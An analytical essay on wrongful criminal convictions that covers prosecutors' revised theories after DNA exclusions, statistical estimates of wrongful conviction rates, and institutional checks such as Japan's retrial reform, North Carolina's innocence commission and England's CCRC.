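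The story model would predict this result. The theory gives jurors a single story that covers both of the conflicting items of evidence, so they don't have to choose between them, and they may not ask how likely the added part is. The participants read summaries and did not deliberate, so the experiments are better evidence that such theories can sway people than of how often they change real verdicts.

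### What a revision costs

Each assumption added to a revised account makes the account less likely, and the reduction is greater the less likely the assumption seemed before anyone knew the DNA result. Suppose someone has raped and murdered a woman, and the other evidence makes it 95% likely that a certain suspect did it alone. Testing then shows that the sperm from her body all came from one other man. The prosecution says she had consensual sex with this man earlier. Suppose also that a rapist leaves no detectable sperm in 20% of cases. These figures are invented, and the table shows how much the conclusion depends on the victim's circumstances.

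| Chance that she had recently had sex with another man | Probability that the suspect is guilty after the test |
|---|---|
| 30% | 65% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the probability of this test result if the suspect is guilty is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, because he must have left no sperm and she must have had a partner. If he is innocent, either the real attacker left the sperm and there was no partner (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56), or the attacker left none and the partner did (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), which gives a total of 0.62. The likelihood ratio is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.1, so the odds of guilt fall from 19 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1.

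The first row might describe a married woman, and there the prosecution's revised theory is reasonable. Police can test it by checking whether the sperm is her husband's. If it is, and the suspect and the other possible perpetrator would have been equally likely to leave no sperm, the exclusion no longer counts against the suspect's guilt and the probability of guilt returns to 95%. If it is not, and there is no other plausible partner, the theory has failed and the suspect is almost certainly innocent. The last row is closer to the case of an 11-year-old girl, where pointing out that the theory is possible would not be enough to save it.

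A legitimate revision should therefore start from assumptions that were reasonably likely beforehand, and should predict something investigators can look for. Unknown accomplices do sometimes exist. In 1983, robbers abducted five people from a restaurant in Kilgore, Texas, and shot them. Courts convicted two men in 2007 and 2008 based on DNA from the restaurant, while DNA from a victim's clothing pointed to a third man. According to Particle.news' *Devan Riggs Identified as Final Suspect in 1983 KFC Murders*, investigators later identified him through genetic genealogy, which traces people through the DNA of their relatives. A group attack was plausible from the start because someone had to control five captives. Prosecutors also didn't need a third man to explain away a test that excluded the other two, since their own DNA tied them to the crime.

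It also helps if prosecutors say in advance what result would change their minds. Bernie Starks had been in prison in Lake County, Illinois, since 1986 for raping a 68-year-old woman when DNA tests excluded him as the source of semen in her underwear. Michael Mermel, who headed the county prosecutor's criminal division, dismissed the result. He said he would be arguing the defence's side if the semen had come from the woman's vagina. The distinction was reasonable, and it made his position testable. Three years later laboratory staff found a missing vaginal swab, and the semen on it was not Starks's either. Mermel still did not change sides, according to Reason's *Super Sperm* (2009).

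### Why prosecutors resist

Prosecutors have some good reasons for caution. As the court in Rivera's case accepted, the lack of a DNA match does not prove innocence. Prosecutors can also point out that a jury heard the witnesses, that appeal judges upheld the verdict, and that victims' families have relied on it. Many prisoners who claim to be innocent are guilty. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett found 63 cases in which DNA testing after conviction had confirmed guilt, but there was no complete list from which to calculate how common this is.

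These are reasons to examine a claim carefully, but they don't explain why some prosecutors adopt theories as unlikely as those in the Rivera case. In *The Zeal Deal* (2004), law professor Daniel Medwed blames much of the resistance on the culture of prosecutors' offices. Convictions bring professional and political rewards, and reopening a case may mean criticising a colleague or police officers the office works with every day. Overworked prosecutors who see many weak claims may also begin to assume the next one is weak too.

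Aviva Orenstein, another law professor, puts more weight on denial in *Facing the Unfaceable* (2011). Most prosecutors see themselves as doing justice, so it is painful to accept that they helped imprison an innocent person while the real culprit went free. They can avoid that pain by revising their theory of the crime. On this view, conscientious prosecutors may find it especially hard to admit a mistake, so appealing to their sense of justice may not be enough.

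Neither explanation proves that a particular prosecutor is wrong, since a stubborn prosecutor may be defending a correct conviction. Prosecutors can also reverse themselves, as they did in the Central Park case. Ryan worked for the office that had obtained the convictions, and the court relied on her affirmation when it set them aside.

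## Estimating how often courts convict the innocent

A prosecutor who thinks wrongful convictions are rare is less likely to take a claim of innocence seriously. In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American convictions at 0.027%. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) calls this claim "silly". *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012) explains that the figure came from the prosecutor Joshua Marquis, who multiplied 340 known wrongful convictions by ten and divided the result by the number of felony convictions in the same period. Nearly all the known errors were in murder and rape cases, but the felony total also included burglary, drug possession and tax evasion, where hardly anyone looks for errors.

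The wrongful conviction rate is the number of innocent people convicted divided by the total number of people convicted. Official records give the total, but nobody knows how many of those people were innocent, because a court that knew a defendant was innocent would have acquitted. Exoneration registries can't fill this gap because they probably miss most errors. Researchers have therefore looked for groups of convictions in which most errors come to light, or for indirect signs of error.

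### Exonerations from death row

Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Death row prisoners nearly always have lawyers, courts review their cases repeatedly, and officials are anxious not to execute an innocent person. Gross and colleagues reasoned that if this scrutiny exposes most of the errors, the share of these prisoners who are exonerated should be close to the share who are innocent.

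"Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death" (2014) covers the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them (1.6%) had been exonerated. This percentage understates the share who were innocent, partly because many of the others had been sentenced recently, and exonerations took ten years on average. Also, 36% had been moved from death row to ordinary prison, mostly with life sentences. Lawyers and courts give such prisoners much less attention, and their exoneration rate was about one eighth of the rate on death row.

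Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a study early, and they handle it with survival analysis. Gross and colleagues used the same technique, with exoneration in place of death. At each exoneration, they calculated the fraction of people still on death row who were not exonerated. They multiplied these fractions and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose 100 people are on death row. Two are exonerated, 48 have their sentences reduced, and later one of the remaining 50 is exonerated. A simple count gives 3%. Survival analysis gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or about 4%, which estimates how many would have been exonerated if no sentences had been reduced.

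For the real prisoners, the result was 4.1% after 21.4 years under threat of execution, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

The method assumes that the people who left death row would have been exonerated as often as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this. They think executed prisoners were less likely to be innocent, because scrutiny increases as an execution approaches, and prisoners with reduced sentences were more likely to be innocent, because judges and governors often show mercy when they doubt a prisoner's guilt. They tested how much this matters by starting with a rate of 2.2%, which assumes that nobody in either group could have been exonerated. When they instead assumed that prisoners with reduced sentences would have been exonerated at twice that rate and executed prisoners not at all, the estimate rose to 4.4%. The doubling is a mild assumption, since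 it makes prisoners with reduced sentences about as likely to be innocent as the whole group.

The estimate is also conservative because it treats everyone who spent more than 21.4 years on death row without being exonerated as guilty. Henry McCollum, a North Carolina man with an intellectual disability, confessed in 1983 to the rape and murder of an 11-year-old girl. He spent 31 years on death row before DNA on a cigarette butt pointed to a serial rapist who had lived beside the field where police found her, as the law professor Thomas recounts in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?*

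Some of the exonerated prisoners may be guilty. The law professor Cassell objects in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate* that the list Gross and colleagues used includes people whose convictions courts overturned on procedural grounds and whom prosecutors could not convict again. The estimate would fall to 3.3% if 20% of the exonerated were guilty, and to 2% if about half were.

Gross and colleagues warn against applying their 4.1% figure to other crimes. Police and prosecutors may pursue weaker cases when someone has been killed, which would make errors more common in capital cases, but no data confirm or refute this. They also think the rate is lower among prisoners who were executed. At 4.1%, more than 50 of those executed in the preceding 35 years would have been innocent. Gross and colleagues do not believe the number is that high, but they consider it all but certain that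 several were innocent.

The law professor Michael Risinger had earlier studied a narrower group, people sentenced to death between 1982 and 1989 for murders that included rape. DNA testing had exonerated 11 of them by early 2006. Allowing for cases in which no sample was available to test, he put the rate at 3.3% or more, with 5% as a generous maximum. The DNA evidence makes their innocence much harder to dispute, but with only 11 cases, by a standard calculation, chance alone could move the estimate between about 1.6% and 5.9%.

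### Stored evidence in Virginia

In Virginia, researchers could check old convictions whether or not the prisoner had claimed innocence. Mary Jane Burton, who tested blood and other body fluids for the state laboratory, attached swabs and cuttings to her paper files, as did the colleagues she trained. These samples survived, although the state destroyed almost all other forensic evidence from the period. A search of more than 534,000 case files found 715 convictions for homicide or sexual assault from 1973 to 1987 that qualified for DNA testing.

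Roman and colleagues focused on the 422 convictions that involved sexual assault, because 92% of tests in the other homicide cases were inconclusive.

| Result of the DNA test | Convictions |
|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 195 |
| Supported guilt | 187 |
| Excluded the convicted person, but did not support innocence | 7 |
| Excluded the convicted person and supported innocence | 33 |

Dividing the 33 apparent wrongful convictions by all 422 convictions gives a rate of 8%, while dividing them by the 227 convictions with a usable result gives 15%. The lower rate assumes that every inconclusive case was a correct conviction, and the higher rate assumes that errors were as common among the inconclusive cases as among the others. Nobody can test either assumption without DNA from the inconclusive cases.

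The researchers had also relied on laboratory files, which often did not explain why a stain mattered. Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues sought court records from 56 courthouses for *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction* (2017). After reading them, they decided that the DNA in about a dozen cases no longer supported innocence. In one case, a co-defendant had testified that both men took part in a rape, the convicted man had confessed to attempted rape, and a urologist had said the convicted man might have been impotent at the time. This evidence could explain why his DNA was missing. But false confessions and false testimony are common in known wrongful convictions, so the team could have removed some wrongful convictions from its count.

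Twenty-nine of the 231 sexual assault convictions with usable results (12.6%) appeared to be wrongful. Walsh and colleagues then gave more weight to the case ages and offence types that were underrepresented among these results, and estimated a rate of 11.6% for all 430 sexual assault convictions in the revised sample. If none of the inconclusive cases was a wrongful conviction, the rate would be 6.7%. Walsh and colleagues say their estimate may be an upper bound, because some of the people convicted in the 29 cases could still be guilty.

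Cassell suspects that the sample was biased. Police may have sent evidence to Burton mainly when the culprit's identity was in dispute, and she may have kept samples mainly from cases she expected to go to trial. Roman and colleagues found that the laboratory assigned cases to Burton in an unbiased way, so her cases were probably like those of her colleagues. But cases that needed laboratory work may still have been more doubtful than other rape cases. Cassell also objects that Walsh and colleagues added five exonerations from before the main testing project. Removing all five would leave 24 of 226, or about 11%, so they affect the estimate less than the inconclusive tests do.

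Police can now test DNA before a trial, so the Virginia figures are a poor guide to how often courts wrongly convict people of sexual assault today. But they show how often courts made this mistake when they had to rely on witnesses, confessions and blood types.

### Asking prisoners

Prisoners usually know whether they committed the crime, but some lie. *Estimating Wrongful Convictions* (Poveda, 2001) reports that 15% of inmates in earlier surveys by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, said they had been wrongly convicted. New York's official records gave a rate of only 1.0% to 1.4% for murder convictions, even though they counted every prisoner a court had ordered released, including those released because of procedural errors.

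Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2018), in *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners*, tried to correct for false claims of innocence. They anonymously surveyed nearly 3,000 people entering a state prison system about their part in the crime. Anonymity removed the main reason to lie, since nobody could win release by claiming innocence. The questions also separated people who said they had nothing to do with the crime from those who complained of an unfair trial or had a legal defence.

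The researchers compared answers that could be checked, such as the offence and the prisoner's age group, with the prison system's overall records. They could not check claims of innocence, so they developed a statistical test to estimate how many were false. They estimated that the wrongful conviction rate was 6% and that 2% of cases involved implausible or false claims of innocence. Claims of innocence varied considerably by offence.

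The result is sensitive to this correction because most prisoners are guilty, so even a small proportion of liars among them can produce many false claims. Suppose 10% of prisoners say they are innocent. If 4% of the guilty are lying, about 6% of all prisoners are innocent, but if 8% are lying, only about 2% are. A survey can also miss innocent people who don't trust a promise of anonymity. Still, this approach covers theft and drug offences, which studies of death row and stored DNA leave out.

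Thomas used formal claims of innocence to estimate the rate of wrongful convictions. A North Carolina commission investigates such claims from convicted felons, and in its first ten years it closed 1,946 claims and helped exonerate 10 people. About 160,000 people were in the state's prisons for felonies at some point during that period. If the commission found every innocent prisoner, the rate would be 0.006%. If every claimant was innocent and every innocent prisoner filed a claim, it would be 1.2%. Thomas thinks the true rate was probably between 0.125% and 0.5%.

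His upper limit holds only if guilty people who file claims outnumber innocent people who do not. If the survey's 6% applied to North Carolina, the state would have had about 9,600 innocent prisoners, and at least four in five of them would never have asked the commission for help. That is possible, since a person with a short sentence may be free before an investigation ends. But the gap between the two estimates is so large that the survey may also have missed some lies.

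### Comparing the judge with the jury

When a judge and a jury disagree about a verdict, at least one of them is wrong. The statistician Bruce Spencer used this to estimate accuracy without knowing which verdicts were correct. Suppose that the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

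In Kalven and Zeisel's trials, judges and juries agreed 78% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.78 gives *p* = 0.87 or *p* = 0.13. We cannot tell from the agreement rate alone which is right, because two people who are nearly always wrong also agree often. If we assume that judges and juries do better than chance, each is right about 87% of the time.

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) applied a more general version of this method to 290 trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona. The judges recorded the verdicts they would have given, and these matched the jury's in 77% of the trials, which again implies an accuracy of about 87%. For Kalven and Zeisel's trials, excluding hung juries, agreement was 80% and the implied accuracy 89%. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg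 and colleagues) also found that agreement had hardly changed in almost 50 years.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful because the judge and jury hear the same witnesses. A coherent false story can persuade both, and the method then counts their shared mistake as a sign of accuracy. In the Rupp case, for example, a second panel reading the same confessions might well have agreed with the first. Suppose that such a story misleads both judge and jury in 10% of trials, and that in the other 90% each is right 86% of the time and their errors are independent. They will agree in about 78% of all trials, but each will be right in only 77%, ten points below the 87% that the simple formula gives. Spencer therefore treats 87% as a probable maximum.

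Accuracy is also different from the rate of wrongful conviction, because many wrong verdicts are acquittals of guilty people. To separate the two kinds of error, Spencer added the judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. He then looked for the mix of truly guilty and truly innocent defendants, and the error rates, that together best reproduced the pattern of verdicts and ratings.

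Under this model, about 28 of every 100 defendants were not guilty. Juries convicted a quarter of them, or 7, along with about 62 of the 72 guilty defendants. Roughly 7 of 69 convictions, or 10%, were therefore wrongful, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Judges appeared more likely than juries to convict innocent defendants (37% versus 25%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

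This 10% is hard to compare with the other estimates. The model cannot distinguish an innocent defendant from a guilty one whose guilt the prosecution failed to prove, because the judge and jury may rate the evidence as weak in both cases. The trials were also not a random sample, and Spencer warns against applying the results to other courts.

### Cassell's lower estimate

Cassell thinks most of these figures are far too high for ordinary crimes. If 3% or 4% of all convictions were wrongful, more than 10,000 innocent people would go to prison in the United States every year. He estimates that the wrongful conviction rate for violent crimes is between 0.016% and 0.062%, a range that includes Scalia's figure.

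He adapts a formula by Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan, who assumed that 5% of convictions at trial were wrongful. In their example, 16 of every 100 convictions come from trials, so 0.8 of them are wrongful trial convictions. Early DNA exonerations included 9 wrongful guilty pleas for every 191 wrongful trial convictions, and applying that ratio adds 0.04. The total is 0.84 wrongful convictions per 100.

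Cassell argues that 5% is much too high a starting point, because it comes from Risinger's capital rape-murders, in which the killer was usually a stranger. About three-quarters of arrests for violent crime are for aggravated assault, and the victim can often name the attacker immediately. He therefore estimates that the conditions for convicting the wrong person exist in at most a quarter of violent crime cases. He also argues that DNA testing would now prevent the errors Risinger found, so he subtracts Risinger's 3.3% from Risinger's maximum of 5% to get 1.7%. Adjusting for guilty pleas lowers the overall rate further.

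Cassell is right that a wrongful conviction rate for capital murder cannot be applied to assault. The exoneration rate is 210 times as high for death sentences as for robbery convictions, and he accepts that much of this difference probably comes from how hard people look for errors. The small number of exonerations for assault is therefore weak evidence that wrongful convictions for it are rare.

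Cassell's adjustment for DNA is harder to defend. He subtracts the errors that DNA testing would catch in rape-murders, then applies the remaining error rate to robberies and assaults, which often leave no DNA to test. Even on death row, only 18 of 142 exonerations came from DNA tests done after conviction.

He also treats many cases as almost free of risk because nobody disputes who was involved, including domestic violence and rapes in which the defendant says the sex was consensual. Yet his definition of a wrongful conviction includes convictions for crimes that never happened. If the accuser lied, the defendant may be innocent even though everyone agrees he was there. About a third of the American exonerations recorded for 2025 involved no crime.

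The figure for guilty pleas has a similar weakness. The 9 pleas came from a list of DNA exonerations, mostly for rape and murder. Someone who pleads guilty to a lesser charge in return for a few months in jail is unlikely to appear on such a list.

In a reply to Thomas, Cassell recalculated the North Carolina rate, added one for Utah, and said both were close to his original estimate. He and Thomas agree that the rates in these states are far below 3% to 5%. But both states' figures depend on reported errors or claims, so they cannot show how many innocent people never came forward.

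The estimates below should not be averaged, because they cover different crimes and periods and do not all define innocence the same way. The evidence for a wrongful conviction rate of several percent is strongest for death sentences. For ordinary felonies, the survey and Cassell's calculation differ by a factor of about 100 or more.

| Method | Convictions covered | Estimated share wrongful | Likely direction of error |
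|---|---|---|---|
| Survival analysis (Gross and colleagues) | US death sentences, 1973–2004 | 4.1% | Too low |
| DNA exonerations (Risinger) | US death sentences for rape-murder, 1982–1989 | 3.3% to 5% | Uncertain, with only 11 exonerations |
| Tests of stored evidence (Walsh and colleagues) | Virginia sexual assaults, 1973–1987 | 11.6% | Probably too high |
| Anonymous survey (Loeffler and colleagues) | People entering one state's prisons | 6% | Too high if more prisoners lied than estimated |
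| Formal claims of innocence (Thomas) | North Carolina felony prisoners, 2007–2016 | 0.125% to 0.5% | Too low if many innocent prisoners never filed |
| Judge–jury agreement (Spencer) | 290 US jury trials, 2000–2001 | 10% | Too low if judge and jury shared errors, too high if unproven guilt counts as innocence |
| Combined component rates (Cassell) | US violent crimes | 0.016% to 0.062% | Too low |

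## Designing institutions that test the prosecution's story

In a large country, even a wrongful conviction rate well below one percent would leave many innocent people in prison, and their freedom should not depend on meeting an unusually careful detective or examiner. Legal systems therefore have some checks that operate before or during the trial, such as rules about what the prosecution must disclose, and others that let a different body reopen the case later. Researchers have tested few of these checks in controlled studies, so much of the evidence comes from individual cases.

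### Opening the file

Police and prosecutors hold most of the evidence, and a false story is easier to believe if the defence never learns what contradicts it. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have had to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, but only if it could reasonably have changed the result. English prosecutors must disclose unused material that might undermine their case or help the defence. Both rules leave the first decision about what to disclose to people who already believe the defendant is guilty, and who may honestly dismiss an alibi witness as mistaken.

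Some American states now require prosecutors to show the defense most of their file. Texas adopted this rule in 2013, after Michael Morton had spent almost 25 years in prison, wrongly convicted of murdering his wife. Police had a record of his three-year-old son describing the killer as a "monster" and saying that his father was not at home, but Morton's lawyers did not get it before the trial. Even an open file omits whatever police never wrote down, and a defendant who pleads guilty early may never see it. Nobody has measured how many wrongful convictions these laws prevent.

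### Requiring support for a confession

Corroboration rules are meant to prevent convictions that rest on a confession alone. Germany has no such rule, which is why the Rupp family's confessions were enough to convict them. Dutch law forbids judges to convict solely on the defendant's own statement. Many American states require independent evidence only that a crime took place, which protects people who confess to murders that never happened but does little for anyone who falsely confesses to a real one.

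Scottish law is stricter and requires two independent sources for the essential facts. But Scottish courts can treat a confession as partly corroborating itself if it contains details that only the culprit should know. An officer who tells a suspect where the weapon was found may therefore be the source of both the confession and its corroboration. Evidence from a witness or forensic examiner influenced by the confession can also satisfy a corroboration rule. A better rule would require the supporting evidence to come from someone who did not know about the confession, or from a record made before it.

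Richard Leo and colleagues proposed in 2006 that American judges also hold a hearing on whether a disputed confession is reliable. The judge would check the confession much as one would under the post-admission narrative test that Leo had proposed with Ofshe. Like that test, the hearing would work best with a full recording. There is no good evidence yet on how often such hearings would separate true confessions from false ones.

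Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later. Kassin and colleagues point out that American appeal courts can uphold a conviction even when the judge wrongly admitted an involuntary confession, if they consider the error harmless. They decide this by looking at the rest of the evidence, which the confession may have influenced.

### Contrary review in the Netherlands

In 2000 someone killed a ten-year-old girl in a park in Schiedam and seriously injured the boy who was with her. Police suspected Cees Borsboom, a passer-by who had called for help. He confessed and then withdrew the confession. Dutch courts convicted him even though the boy's description did not fit him and DNA from the scene was not his. In 2004 another man confessed, and his DNA matched the DNA from the scene.

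After an official inquiry, Dutch police and prosecutors introduced contrary review, in which someone outside the team reads the file and argues against its theory. The prosecution service also set up "reflection chambers", where colleagues discuss difficult cases. Both measures are meant to counter tunnel vision before a case reaches court. As noted earlier, the contrarians' advice seldom changes a case's course, but it would be harder to ignore if the team had to reply in writing and put both the advice and the reply in the dossier for the judges and the defence.

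The Netherlands also set up a committee to re-examine closed cases. Its work led to the reopening of Lucia de Berk's case.

### Helping jurors and making judges explain

Jurors may not know that innocent people confess, so the defence sometimes asks a psychologist to explain it. Judges do not always allow this testimony, and the jury at Juan Rivera's third trial never heard from the psychologist Saul Kassin. The judge can also warn the jury, which costs less than hiring an expert. Since 2004, when police did not record an interrogation and the defence asks for a warning, Massachusetts judges have had to tell jurors to treat the confession with great caution.

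Warnings and experts are useful only if they help jurors tell good evidence from bad. In 2015, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson tested New Jersey's detailed jury instructions on eyewitness evidence. Mock jurors who received them convicted less often, whether the identification was strong or weak. The instructions made jurors more sceptical in general, which protects innocent defendants but also helps guilty ones.

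American and English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, whereas Dutch, German and Japanese judges must explain theirs in writing. Written reasons let an appeal court see which evidence the judges relied on and whether they answered the defence. This matters in England, where the government has proposed letting judges try more cases without a jury. The law reform charity JUSTICE argues in *Government's Criminal Court Reforms* that the plans carry risks for appeals and access to justice. But written reasons do not show how a court reached its decision, because judges can write a persuasive justification afterwards. One of the judges who convicted Iwao Hakamada later said that he had written a judgment he did not believe.

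### Iwao Hakamada and Japan's retrial law

In June 1966 someone killed a family of four in Shizuoka, Japan, and set fire to their house. Police suspected Hakamada, a former boxer who worked for the father's miso company. He confessed after about three weeks of questioning, often for 12 hours a day. According to the confession, he had worn pyjamas during the killings. More than a year after the crime, during the trial, workers found five bloodstained garments in a miso tank. Prosecutors then changed their account and said he had worn those.

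The court excluded 44 of Hakamada's 45 written statements but admitted the last. Japan's constitution forbids conviction on a confession alone, and the court used the clothes as supporting evidence. It sentenced him to death in 1968. Norimichi Kumamoto, the judge who wrote the judgment, revealed in 2007 that he had thought Hakamada innocent but had been outvoted by his two colleagues.

Hakamada's first application for a retrial took 27 years and failed. During the second, prosecutors disclosed hundreds of items they had held for decades, including colour photographs in which the bloodstains were still reddish. Experiments for the defence indicated that blood would have darkened after a year in miso. A court ordered a retrial and released him in 2014, but prosecutors appealed, and the retrial did not begin until 2023. In September 2024 the court acquitted him and found that investigators had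 fabricated the clothes. Neither the corroboration rule nor the written reasons had prevented the wrongful conviction.

Retrials in Japan are extremely rare. About 0.6% of retrial applications succeeded from 2019 to 2023, according to Supreme Court figures in Yokota's *1,218 Retrial Applications Concluded in Five Years and 7 Orders to Reopen* (2026). In 2023, judges dismissed 121 applications solely because they did not meet the legal grounds for a retrial. In 115 of those cases, the judges did not examine the facts at all.

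Hakamada's case led to a reform that parliament passed on 17 July 2026. The table compares that reform with an opposition bill that the lower house rejected, using details from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *再審開始への検察官抗告、「十分な根拠」がある場合に限定 改正刑訴法が8月施行* (2026).

| | New law | Rejected bill |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors' appeals against a retrial | Only with "sufficient grounds" | Banned |
| Evidence held by prosecutors | Judges must order relevant items if they consider it appropriate | Judges must order disclosure on request, with few exceptions |
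| List of that evidence | Left for a future review | Judges could see it |
| Applications already under way | Mostly under the old rules | Under the new rules |

The limit on appeals took effect in August, and the rules on evidence must take effect by July 2027. The government also has to publish prosecutors' reasons for appealing, and courts should try to decide each appeal within a year. The "sufficient grounds" requirement probably would not have stopped the appeal in Hakamada's case, since a higher court agreed with the prosecutors in 2018 before the Supreme Court intervened. Leaving out the list of evidence is a serious gap, because judges need to know that an item exists before they can order its disclosure.

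Hakamada's 93-year-old sister Hideko said in June that the bill had come about 50% of the way from where it started, according to *「まだまだ黙ってない」/袴田ひで子さん 改正訴える決意* (2026), an article in しんぶん赤旗, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposed the law. A prisoner can die before a retrial is granted. Asada and Lau (2026), in *A man was jailed for murder*, describe relatives gathering at Hiromu Sakahara's grave, 15 years after his death, to tell him that he would have a retrial.

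### Appeals and prosecutors' own reviews

Appeal judges in jury systems have some reason to be reluctant to reassess witnesses, because the jurors saw the witnesses testify and the judges usually read a transcript. But jurors who never learned that police had supplied the details in a confession were no better placed to judge it, so deferring to them protects a verdict based on the wrong information.

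Some American prosecutors have set up conviction integrity units to review their own offices' cases. Dallas County, Texas, started one of the best known in 2007 and could test many old claims because the county had kept its DNA evidence. These units can open police files without litigation, and judges give great weight to a prosecutor's admission of error. But the units belong to the office that won the conviction, and a newly elected chief prosecutor can close them or cut their staff. Many units have never recorded an exoneration. A unit is more credible if its lawyers did not work on the original cases and it publishes the reasons for its decisions.

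### North Carolina's commission

In 2006, North Carolina created a state agency to handle innocence claims independently of the prosecution and defence, with powers to search for evidence and compel witnesses. Its staff screen and investigate claims, and eight commissioners, including a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a sheriff and a victim advocate, hear the strongest. The commissioners can send a case to three judges, who can exonerate the convicted person only if they unanimously find clear and convincing evidence of innocence.

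The North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission received 236 claims in 2025 and has received 4,296 since it opened in 2007, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It has heard 20 cases and counts 16 exonerations, or about one for every 270 claims. Its greatest advantage may be its ability to find missing evidence. In 30 cases it located files or physical evidence that other agencies had declared lost or destroyed, and 80% of its exonerations involved evidence that was supposedly missing.

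More than 60% of the rejected claims failed because they offered no reliable new evidence, for example because the jury had already heard the evidence presented. Requiring such evidence keeps the caseload manageable, but it excludes an innocent person whose jury believed the wrong witness. The commission also depends on the judges who hear its cases. In 2022 a panel refused to clear four men who had confessed as teenagers to a fatal robbery. In September 2025 another court, relying partly on the commission's investigation, overturned their convictions. The state's appeal court is now reviewing that ruling.

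The commission has had to defend its existence as well. The state Senate voted in 2025 to abolish it, although it continues to operate.

### Peter Sullivan and the Criminal Cases Review Commission

England, Wales and Northern Ireland have a larger body, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC). It grew out of a royal commission that the government announced in 1991, on the day the Court of Appeal freed the Birmingham Six. The CCRC investigates convictions and can send them back to an appeal court, but cannot overturn them. It may normally refer a case only if there is a "real possibility" that the court would not uphold the conviction. Since 1997 it has referred fewer than 3% of applications, and about 70% of those referrals have succeeded. The high success rate may mean that it chooses well, or that it holds back deserving cases that are harder to win.

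Peter Sullivan was convicted in 1987 of murdering Diane Sindall, 21, in Merseyside. He had confessed without a lawyer present and then withdrawn the confession, and the prosecution also relied on bite marks. In 2008 he asked the CCRC to look into DNA evidence. Its experts thought a test was unlikely to produce a usable profile, and the CCRC turned him down. He applied again in 2021, and the CCRC had semen from the victim's body tested. The DNA came from another man. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in May 2025, after Sullivan had spent 38 years in custody.

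Techniques had improved by then, so a test in 2008 might have failed, and testing can use up a sample. But deciding whether to test is different from deciding whether to refer. Even a small chance of a decisive result can justify a test if the alternative is decades in prison.

The CCRC also twice rejected applications from Andrew Malkinson, who spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. The presence of another man's DNA had been known about since 2007. An independent review severely criticised the CCRC's handling of the case, and the CCRC's chair left in January 2025.

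The following month the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, opened a consultation on appeals. Its paper *Criminal appeals* provisionally proposes that the CCRC form its own view of whether a conviction is unsafe instead of predicting what the court will do, and that an independent inspectorate oversee the CCRC. It also asks whether a national archive should store evidence from trials. The Law Commission planned to make final recommendations in 2026, which the government can accept or reject.

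The Justice Gap reports that Penney Lewis, the commissioner in charge, thinks the present test can make the CCRC investigate too narrowly. Graham Zellick, a former CCRC chair, calls that criticism a distraction. He puts more blame on the Court of Appeal and says some of its judges have limited experience of criminal law.

Colin Norris's case gives Zellick's argument some support. Norris, a nurse in Leeds, was convicted of killing four elderly patients with insulin and trying to kill a fifth. The prosecution said that so many cases of severe low blood sugar were extremely unlikely to have occurred naturally. By 2011 a leading insulin expert had publicly disputed that claim, but the CCRC did not refer the case until 2021, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in 2025. The Justice Gap's *‘Kafkaesque’* reports his lawyers' complaint that the judges ignored important arguments. Prosecution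 experts had answered that the deaths were medically distinct and that the patients' blood sugar kept falling despite treatment. A new referral test would make no difference to Norris if the court weighed the experts correctly, and even if the court was wrong, the test would only send him back to it.

Some late corrections could have come earlier without any change to the test. In November 2026 a court quashed the 1972 convictions of two young men because of the role of a corrupt railway policeman, Derek Ridgewell, according to the CCRC's *Crown Court quashes 1970s convictions involving corrupt police officer*. Ridgewell had gone to prison in 1980. The University of York's *Researchers call for automatic reviews of convictions linked to imprisoned police officers* (2026) describes a proposal for the state to review an officer's past cases automatically when the officer is jailed for serious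 misconduct. Such a review would not depend on a convicted person knowing how to apply.

### The dispute over Lucy Letby

The CCRC's most closely watched case is that of Lucy Letby, a nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. Juries convicted her in 2023 and 2024 of murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven others, and she is serving 15 whole-life sentences. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal after each trial.

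The prosecution relied on evidence that Letby was on duty when the babies died or collapsed, and on medical experts who said that someone had injected air into some of them. Blood tests on two babies appeared to show that someone had given them insulin. Police also found medical records at her home and a note that included the words "I am evil I did this". Defenders of the verdicts add that the first jury considered the charges separately, since it acquitted her on some and could not agree on others.

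In February 2025 a panel of 14 specialists, led by the Canadian neonatologist Shoo Lee, said it had found no medical evidence of murder. The panel attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care. Lee said the prosecution had misapplied a paper he co-wrote on air in the bloodstream. Other critics say that the insulin test was not reliable enough to prove poisoning, and that the duty chart left out deaths that did not fit the pattern. Letby's supporters read the note as the writing of a distressed woman, because it also contained denials.

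The defence had consulted medical experts before the trial but did not call them. Appeal judges will ask why they should hear such evidence now. Requiring this justification stops defendants from holding experts back in case the first trial goes badly, but it could also keep an innocent person in prison because of her lawyers' tactics.

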